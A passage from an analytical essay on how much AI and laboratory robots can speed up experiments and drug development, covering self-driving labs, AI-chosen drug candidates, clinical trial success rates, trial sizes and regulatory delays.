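EI = (μ − y*) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), where z = (μ − y*) / σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z.

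Suppose the best yield of a reaction so far is 70%, and the robot can try one of three temperatures next.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50°C | 60% | 5 points | 0.04 points |
| 80°C | 72% | 2 points | 2.2 points |
| 110°C | 65% | 15 points | 3.8 points |

The software picks 110°C, even though the model predicts a higher yield at 80°C, because the prediction for 110°C is so uncertain that the true yield could be far above 70%. If the robot then measures 58%, the refitted model will predict low yields near 110°C with much less uncertainty, and the software will probably choose 80°C next.

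### Claimed and measured gains

Argonne National Laboratory put the potential gain from combining AI with laboratory robots at tens to hundreds of times, in an article republished by AZoM. At the time, its own system was not yet faster overall than a human scientist. Ian Foster, who co-leads the project, said a person cannot perform 1,000 experiments simultaneously, and his colleague Ilke Arslan said robots can work through the night. A robot that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times a person's 40-hour week, so a gain in the hundreds would have to come mostly from running experiments in parallel.

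Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed what researchers have measured. They define the acceleration factor as

AF = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the software needs

where both have to reach the same result. The factor measures only how well the software chooses, because it counts experiments and not days. Across 33 reported cases it ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. It tended to be higher when the software had more variables to adjust.

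The measured speedup depends heavily on the reference method, which in most cases was random choice. Someone choosing at random needs 69 experiments for an even chance of hitting one of the best 1% of recipes (0.99^69 is about 0.5), but chemists do much better. In one simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten, a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

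The software had a clearer advantage on a reaction with ten variables. Using reaction data they had already collected, researchers compared it with 50 expert chemists. The chemists got yields 15% higher in the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. A general AI that knows chemistry might start as well as the chemists and then improve as steadily as the software. In AI research, the best model also did better than human experts in TasteVal's comparison.

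The factor also depends on the target. In a search for tough 3D structures, researchers tested 600 designs three times each, and the software found a better design than any of these with 18 times fewer experiments. With a different target, the factor in the same study is 56. The highest factor, 100, comes from a simulated search for metal film recipes, in which the software matched 10,000 random samples in 100 steps. Only seven of the 33 factors come from new physical experiments. Their median is higher, at 18, but none of the seven comes from a comparison between the software and people.

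### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The products of a fast laboratory also have to be identified correctly. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots make inorganic powders. According to Chemistry World, the team reported that the A-Lab had run 21 experiments a day for 17 days and produced 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

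Other chemists soon disputed the A-Lab's results. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that two thirds of its successes were probably known materials, in which different elements share the same positions at random, whereas the predicted crystals gave each element its own positions. The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which can have trouble telling such crystals apart.

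The A-Lab team rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand and explained in an *Author Correction* that by "new" it had meant new to the software that predicted the materials, not necessarily new to science. According to Helix, the correction appeared in January 2026 and reduced the count to 36 compounds. Making 36 compounds in 17 days, about two a day, is still fast. But if only new materials count as results, the speed-up may have been zero. It also took chemists more than two years to settle what the robots had produced in those 17 days. AI is much better at analysis now than in 2023 and could probably have caught some of the mistakes, but resolving an ambiguous X-ray pattern sometimes requires a different kind of measurement.

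### 36,000 mixtures in six months

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a self-driving laboratory to make proteins more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria, so nobody has to grow living cells for each test. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed the mixtures and robots tested 36,000 of them in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

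The laboratory achieved this by running many tests at once. Most mixtures still had to incubate for about 20 hours. If all the mixtures in a round had incubated together, the six rounds would have needed five days of incubation, or about 3% of the six months. The biology therefore caused very little of the delay. The laboratory also prepared and measured hundreds of plates, and its staff stopped to fix problems, such as ingredients that the robots could not dispense accurately. The last three rounds took only two months, and more machines and better planning could shorten all of this work.

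It is hard to say how much GPT-5's choices contributed. Before the fourth round, the researchers gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Around the same time, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can separate the effects of these changes.

The robots' small, fast tests also did not always predict results in larger containers. Two of the best mixtures each made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in ordinary tubes. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid, one made 0.29 grams and the other 0.72, though the second figure varied a lot between repeats. A laboratory using only the plates might have rejected the first mixture, which turned out to be the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results cover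 one protein and one system, and that people still had to handle ingredients and improve the procedures. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six showed up on a standard test.

### Choosing drugs to test

Two papers published in *Nature* in May 2026 describe AI systems that chose experiments for people to carry out. One, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), covers the Google DeepMind agent that ranked the right explanation first for José Penadés. The researchers asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists picked five of its top 30 suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against the disease, and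 one of the three they tested inhibited the cells.

Four successes out of eight is a high rate, but the team did not test a comparison group of drugs chosen another way. The specialists' selection may also explain some of the successes. A reader of Blekhman's essay suggested a cheap remedy, testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones and comparing the two groups' success rates.

A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may not help patients. Binimetinib, one of the drugs that worked in the dish, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial of leukaemia patients who had received many other treatments. Co-Scientist suggested it for newly diagnosed patients instead. That may be a good idea, but doctors would need another trial to find out.

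The other system, Robin, comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit led by Sam Rodriques. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how it looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells in the retina to clear away debris. People tested ten drugs, and Robin analysed the results and suggested more. The best drug in the second round was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. The project took two and a half months, including building Robin.

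The work was quick partly because the tests used cells in a dish. The same reader of Blekhman's essay notes that Robin had proposed using natural debris and cells taken directly from human retinas. The laboratory used beads and a standard cell line instead because they were faster and easier to get. The version in *Nature* adds a test in the more realistic human retinal cells. Both systems used models that are now old, and current models would probably choose better. Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0, and Robin on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

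### From 64 weeks to 12

The drug company Novo Nordisk told CNA in November 2026 that AI had cut the number of cycles of designing, making and testing new molecules from around eight to three, and the length of each cycle from eight weeks to four. If the cycles run one after another, the work used to take about 64 weeks and now takes 12, which is about 5.3 times faster. Having fewer cycles accounts for a factor of about 2.7, and shortening them accounts for a factor of 2.

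These are the company's own round numbers, and they cover only one stage of a project. Saving 52 weeks in that stage would cut a three-year project to two years, a speed-up of 1.5, if nothing else changed. Novartis reports a similar gain for all the work up to choosing a drug candidate, which fell from three years to between 18 months and two years. Sanofi's head of computational research expects early discovery to take 20% to 25% less time within two years, and perhaps half as long within five.

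Laboratories can greatly shorten an experimental cycle by removing queues. Blekhman describes a San Francisco start-up, Capable, which says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed-up did not come from AI. That is a fair conclusion about the length of each cycle, but the number of cycles needed still depends on how good the designs are.

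### Work at the bench

AI could also help people who do experiments by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, they tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

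So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. There were some signs of a benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. This difference was just short of statistical significance in the full group but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

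The result is also dated, because the trial ended in August 2025 and GPT-5 was available only for its last two weeks. Models of the time often gave wrong DNA sequences and ingredients, and novices could not spot the mistakes. Today's models are much stronger, people have had more practice with them, and a trained biologist would notice more of the remaining errors. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how much current AI could speed up a professional laboratory.

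In a survey of professionals by the Pistoia Alliance, a nonprofit life-science group, only 1% said AI had value in the "wet" laboratory, where people handle real samples, and 13% saw value in automating workflows and experiments, R&D World reports. More than half (54%) said it was helping teams that prepare documents for regulators. The answers describe how companies use AI now, not what robots could eventually do.

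Ashu Singhal, co-founder of the laboratory software company Benchling, divides experiments into rough thirds: repetitive tests that laboratories can automate themselves, experiments they can send to outside contractors, and one-off experiments that may never be worth automating. If setting up a robot takes 100 hours and saves two hours per run, the laboratory needs 50 runs to recover the setup time. If each third took an equal share of working time, laboratory work would go at most three times faster, even if the first two thirds took no time at all.

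Singhal's argument depends on the cost of setting up a robot, which AI could reduce. If an AI could program a general-purpose robot in two hours, the robot would break even after one run. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes an early version, an AI from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot, though an expert still has to check them. The chief executive of Medra, a robotics start-up, says its systems can operate more than 75% of the instruments scientists already use.

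Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects humanoid robots to handle mice and slice tissue in the coming years, so that laboratories can run day and night and find treatments by trial and error on an enormous scale. Arslan thought humanoid robots in laboratories might be 10 to 15 years away. Robots would do little to shorten the time that cells and animals take to grow.

### Cells, animals and large instruments

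Many human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, so growing one edited cell into a million takes 20 doublings, or about 20 days. A more sensitive instrument that needed only 1,000 cells would cut this to ten doublings, or about ten days. Some questions can be studied in *E. coli* instead, which can divide every 20 minutes and complete 20 doublings in under seven hours. Cell-free methods for making proteins can give results the same day.

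Breeding mice with the right combination of genes takes many months, as Blekhman points out. Biologists can sometimes save generations by editing an embryo's genes, but they still have to wait for the mouse to be born and grow up. Organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells, can replace some animal tests and have the advantage of being human tissue. Researchers tested Co-Scientist's suggestions for liver scarring on organoids. But a liver organoid has no bloodstream, kidneys or brain, so it can't show how a drug spreads through the body or whether it harms another organ.

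Experiments on ageing are harder to shorten, because a mouse lives for two or three years. A laboratory that keeps a supply of old mice can start testing a treatment meant for old animals at once, but if the treatment has to begin in youth, the researchers must either wait or use an animal with a shorter life. The worm *C. elegans* lives for only a few weeks, but it has no bones or lungs and does not get most of the diseases that kill old people. Measuring chemical signs of ageing in the blood could show within months whether a treatment works, but like early signs of liver damage, these signs are useful only once somebody has checked them against long-term results.

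Construction time also limits experiments that need large instruments. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took about ten years to build. AI could shorten the design work, and robots might speed up construction, but people would still have to dig tunnels, manufacture thousands of magnets and test them together. In the meantime, physicists can search old data for effects they missed, add better detectors to existing machines, or look for a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Astronomers can sometimes use natural events, such as exploding stars, in place of an accelerator, though they cannot choose when one happens or repeat it.

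## Drug development and the time taken by human trials

Tests in animals and organoids can identify many bad drugs, but a new drug still has to be tested in people. Human trials take up most of the time needed to develop a drug, and most drugs that enter them fail.

### From target to approval

Drug researchers usually start with a target, a protein they think drives a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, adjust the molecule until the body can absorb and tolerate it, and test it on cells and animals. Three phases of human trials follow, then a review by a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trade group BIO published averages for 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021).

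| Stage | Main question | Average time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe enough, and how does the body handle it? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients, and at what dose? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large trial? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the four shares gives 7.9%, so about one in 13 drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. *Sources & Evidence* cites a 2019 analysis of more than 21,000 compounds by Wong, Siah and Lo, who counted differently and put the success rate at 13.8%. Better tools have not obviously raised the rate. *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology* reports that it was about 10% in 2014 and closer to 8% by 2020, although CRISPR and machine learning both spread through biology in those years.

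### Twelve years or eight

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, thinks AI could cut the average drug development time from 12 years to about eight within a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. If early discovery takes about four of the 12 years, an AI that did all of it instantly would still leave eight, so faster discovery alone could speed up the development of one drug by a factor of at most 1.5. Narasimhan's forecast equals that limit, so some of the saving would have to come from shorter trials unless discovery took almost no time.

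Companies report smaller gains so far. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) cites a survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders, which found that AI was shortening the work before human trials by as much as 70%. If that work takes four years, a 70% cut would reduce the total from 12 years to 9.2, making development about 1.3 times as fast.

Narasimhan also hopes that the share of drugs that succeed in human trials will rise from 8% to 12%. If 100 drugs a year enter trials, that would raise the number of new drugs from eight a year to 12 for as long as the higher success rate lasted. Shortening development by four years would bring each drug to patients four years sooner, but it wouldn't change the number of new drugs a year.

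### How AI-designed drugs have fared

The number of AI-designed drugs in human trials is growing slowly. CNA reports that researchers counted 129 candidates at 69 companies in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier. IntuitionLabs describes a count of 117, apparently the one by Haque and Sai-Palm in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, in which 60 drugs had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II. The Business Times' *AI for life science* gives a higher total of roughly 175 programmes, none of which had received FDA approval by August 2026.

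According to PYMNTS, 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry, though the data are limited. The data company PitchBook had earlier put the figures at 40% and 29%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook had only ten completed trials to analyze. The 40% matches a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, in which four of ten drugs succeeded in Phase II.

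Four successes out of ten is weak evidence of an advantage. If AI made no difference and each drug had a 29% chance of success, at least four of ten would succeed about a third of the time. A success in an eleventh trial would raise the rate to 45%. Researchers would need about 67 completed Phase II trials for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 45% from 29%.

The comparison could also be unfair. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that many results come from their own announcements. A drug "advances" when its owner decides to keep developing it, and a small company with one main drug has strong reasons to do so. AI companies may also do better because they choose well-understood targets.

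The Phase I figures are stronger, with 21 of 24 drugs succeeding in Jayatunga and colleagues' analysis. That result would be very unlikely by chance if the true success rate were 52%. PitchBook expects AI to raise the overall success rate from about 8% to 18%. Multiplying success rates of 85% for Phase I and 40% for Phase II by the usual rates for later stages gives the same figure. But Phase I mainly tests whether people can tolerate a drug. If AI gets more well-tolerated but ineffective drugs through Phase I, more will fail in Phase II. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, also warns that the early advantage might not last.

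The leading AI-designed drug is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for the lung-scarring disease mentioned earlier. Insilico used AI to pick both the target and the molecule. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that the drug improved breathing in a Phase II trial of 71 patients. In September 2026, Insilico began treating patients in a Phase III trial, which should end in late 2029.

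A psoriasis pill owned by Takeda is awaiting an FDA decision. Its designers used software from the company Schrödinger that combines physics simulations with machine learning, but Schrödinger did not call this AI at the time. Whether the pill would be the first approved AI-designed drug depends on how "AI-designed" is defined.

In another Phase III trial, Moderna and Merck used AI to choose which features of each patient's tumour a personalised vaccine should target. The vaccine, given with an existing cancer drug, met the trial's goals for keeping cancer from returning. This is good evidence that AI can help tailor a treatment, but weak evidence about whether it can find new drugs.

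Other projects have stopped early. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial, and Recursion shelved three drugs in May 2025 to cut costs, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, had expected to start its first human trials by the end of 2026 but was still preparing for them in late November.

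### Why Phase II matters most

An analysis by Andreas Bender and colleagues, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026, described AI's clinical impact as "disappointingly limited" (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*). Shaywitz (2026), a co-author of the analysis, explains in *AI in Drug R&D* that they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different stages and found that better success in human trials, especially around Phase II, helped most.

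BIO's figures imply that halving the Phase II failure rate, from 71% to about 36%, would lead to 2.2 times as many approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials. The same halving would give 1.5 times as many in Phase I and 1.4 times as many in Phase III. A drug that fails in Phase II has typically spent about six years in human trials. If researchers need that failure to improve their understanding of the disease, each round of learning takes at least that long.

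Most AI work has gone into an earlier problem, finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of data on it. Databases hold more than a million molecules known to act on biological targets, but companies have turned only a few thousand into drugs. A molecule that binds well may still fail to reach the right tissue, or its target may have little to do with the disease. Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company Insitro, compares molecules that act on the wrong target to keys for the wrong locks. Shaywitz adds that some drugs fail for other reasons, such as a badly designed trial.

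Both Koller and Bender's team want researchers to measure more of the relevant human biology, because even the largest single-cell datasets cover very little of it. A better model of the data won't help patients if the data do not predict what happens in them.

This evidence mostly concerns older and narrower AI than the kind Amodei describes. At the pace in BIO's table, and allowing four years for early discovery, a drug whose target an AI chose in 2026 would finish Phase II around 2036. The drugs finishing Phase II now come from much weaker systems. So the present results do not show whether current AI is good or bad at choosing targets.

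### More drugs for the same targets

Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist at Atlas Venture who describes himself as a believer in AI for biology, expects AI to lower the drug industry's productivity for three to five years before raising it. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises his argument from October 2026. AI lets small teams do design work that once took a large company, but its predictions are poor outside familiar biology, so the teams produce many drugs for the same well-known targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets.

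Companies developing AI-designed drugs compete for safety testing, manufacturing and trial patients. If 100 companies are testing drugs against the same target, and each needs 300 patients for a Phase II trial, they need 30,000 in total. If only 5,000 suitable patients a year agree to take part, the trials will take six years to fill, however quickly AI designed the drugs. If the target turns out not to drive the disease, all 100 drugs will fail for the same reason.

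Drug companies were already concentrating on popular targets before today's AI. Shaywitz cites Koller's figures for 2024, when about a quarter of drug-target pairings involved 37 targets. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled over the previous decade, while the number of new targets each year had fallen sharply. According to a16z's *Uneven Frontiers*, the number of drugs per target rose from two or three to seven or eight over two decades.

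Booth's argument is mainly about returns to investors. He acknowledges that patients can benefit from a crowded field, because the tenth drug for a target may be better than the first. Companies could also use AI to drop weak drugs before trials. But they have good commercial reasons to prefer a familiar target, since someone else has already shown that it matters, and cheaper design alone does not change that.

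### Very effective drugs and smaller trials

Amodei expects AI to shorten the trials too. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argues that many trials are slow because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work. A drug with a large, obvious effect needs a smaller trial, and regulators approve it more readily.

The statistics support him. To compare a drug with a placebo, a trial needs roughly

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

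people in each group. Here d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much patients vary. The usual choices are z₁ = 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Together they make the top of the formula about 15.7.

If patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial of a drug that lowers it by three points (d = 0.2) needs about 392 people per group. A trial of a drug that lowers it by 12 points (d = 0.8) needs about 25. The formula squares d, so detecting an effect four times as large takes about a sixteenth as many people.

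The time saved is smaller because each patient still has to take the drug long enough for an effect to appear. The figures below assume that a company recruits 20 patients a month.

| Time each patient must be followed | Trial length, d = 0.2 | Trial length, d = 0.8 | Speed-up of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42 months | 5.5 months | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 51 months | 14.5 months | 3.5 |
| 3 years | 75 months | 38.5 months | 2 |

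Imatinib, a Novartis drug for a form of leukaemia, is a good example of what Amodei has in mind. In its first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. Although imatinib is one of the most effective cancer drugs ever made, the FDA did not approve it until May 2001, just under three years after the first patient took it. BIO's average from the start of Phase I to approval is 10.5 years, about 3.6 times as long.

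A reader of an Asimov Press essay on trials thought regulators would not need 15 years of studies if a general AI designed a drug for a chronic disease and every patient was healthy in every measurable way a few months later. This is plausible for a disease whose symptoms are already visible and can disappear, but it applies much less to preventive treatments.

### What a large effect does not shorten

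Researchers can show that a drug prevents broken bones only after some people who don't take it break a bone. Phase III trials for osteoporosis typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, according to a passage quoted by a reader at Asimov Press. If 2% of untreated patients break a bone in a year, a one-year trial of a drug that halves the risk needs about 2,300 people per group. A trial of a drug that prevents 90% of fractures still needs about 520 per group, because 98% of patients would not have had a fracture that year even without treatment.

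Researchers face a similar wait with diseases that develop slowly. If untreated patients take three years to show a measurable loss of memory, researchers can't tell much sooner whether a drug has prevented it, even if the drug works perfectly. A drug that restored lost memory could show its effect earlier. Shaywitz points out that no amount of computing can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster.

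Small trials also miss harms. If a drug injures one patient in 100, a trial that gives it to 25 people has only a 22% chance of including such a patient. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that affects one in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. International guidelines for drugs that people take for years call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, including at least 100 for a year. Regulators accept less for a fatal disease, because patients have more to lose by waiting.

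### The COVID-19 vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines are the best case for fast trials, and Amodei uses them as an example. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received the vaccine in March, Phase III began in July, and the FDA authorised it in December. The whole process took about 11 months, roughly a thirteenth of Narasimhan's 12-year average. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days, less than 1% of those 11 months.

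The comparison makes Covid-19 vaccine development look slightly faster than it was, because scientists had already spent years on mRNA and related coronaviruses. But the trials were exceptionally fast. Governments paid companies to prepare later stages before earlier ones had finished, and to manufacture doses that might have proved useless. Regulators reviewed results as they arrived, and tens of thousands of people volunteered within months.

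Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine was very effective, but showing this took a trial in which more than 43,000 people received injections. Eight people in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%. Fewer than 1% of the placebo group fell ill, so a trial of a few dozen people would probably have recorded no cases. The trial produced a result quickly because the virus was spreading fast. If the disease had been a tenth as common, a trial of the same size would have taken about ten times as long to record as many cases.

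Amodei thinks the COVID-19 vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. Deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus could have saved some of the time. When British researchers did this with young, healthy people in 2021, about half became infected. At that rate, a trial with roughly ten people per group could detect that a 95% effective vaccine works. But such a trial would have shown little about older people or side effects, and the FDA wanted researchers to follow at least half of the participants in the large trials for two months after their last dose. mRNA vaccines occasionally inflame the heart, mostly in young men, but doctors noticed this only after millions of people had taken them.

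### Recruitment and paperwork

Much of a trial's length is unrelated to how fast the body responds. In the Phase III trial of rentosertib, each of the 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but the trial will run for about 39 months, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The 47 hospitals involved have to enroll an average of fewer than seven patients each. If all the patients enrolled on the first day, the trial could finish in a little over a year, about a third of the planned time.

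AI can search medical records for suitable patients, choose hospitals and draft documents. Past data and simulations suggest that it improves recruitment and could reduce the number of patients needed in a trial, according to *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, but few randomised trials have tested whether using it leads to better results for patients. Bijan Salehizadeh, a health-care investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, expects AI to help mostly with statistics and medical writing. He doubts it will do much for the harder work of negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients at each one.

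Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* compares slow clinical trials to homebuilding in London, where planning rules and local opposition, rather than a lack of design ideas, slow construction. The comparison fits delays caused by recruitment and contracts better than delays caused by slowly progressing diseases. The essay also argues that AI needs data from small, early human studies before it can design much better drugs. Making those studies easier to start would therefore help with both design and testing.

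The RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments shows how much good organisation can speed up a trial. British researchers enrolled their first patient nine days after drafting the plan, used short forms and recruited through ordinary hospitals across the country. Within about 100 days they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. It reduced deaths within 28 days modestly, from 25.7% to 22.9%, and detecting this effect took more than 6,000 patients. A trial can therefore detect a modest effect quickly if patients are plentiful and the outcome comes soon, but a rare disease would offer neither advantage.

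AI can sometimes make a whole study unnecessary. Sanofi told CNA that it had saved at least a year on an asthma drug, lunsekimig, by using AI to choose the dose instead of running a separate trial. Cutting a year from a 12-year project makes it about 1.09 times as fast. This is one company's account of one drug, and nobody knows how often regulators would accept the same shortcut.

Reform has already shortened the final review. After a 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, typical review times fell from about two years to a little over one. In 2025 the agency introduced vouchers that aim to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months, down from 10 to 12. AI could help reviewers read applications faster, but even removing the review would shorten drug development by only about a year. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago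 who worked on the count of 129 drugs, told CNA that he did not expect AI-designed drugs to win approval any faster, because of delays in trials and at regulators.

Rules about what a trial must measure could matter much more. If regulators accepted a change in bone density as proof that an osteoporosis drug works, a trial could be far smaller and would not have to wait for fractures. But a drug may raise bone density without preventing fractures. In a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about a third over four years, but the new bone was weak, and the women who took the drug had more fractures outside the spine than those on placebo.

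AI could search old trials for better substitute measures, but somebody would still have to check them against long-term results, as with the blood signs of ageing. Shaywitz notes that companies have little reason to pay for this work, because a proven measure helps their competitors as much as it helps them. Public funders could pay for it instead, and every later drug for the same disease could then use the shorter test.
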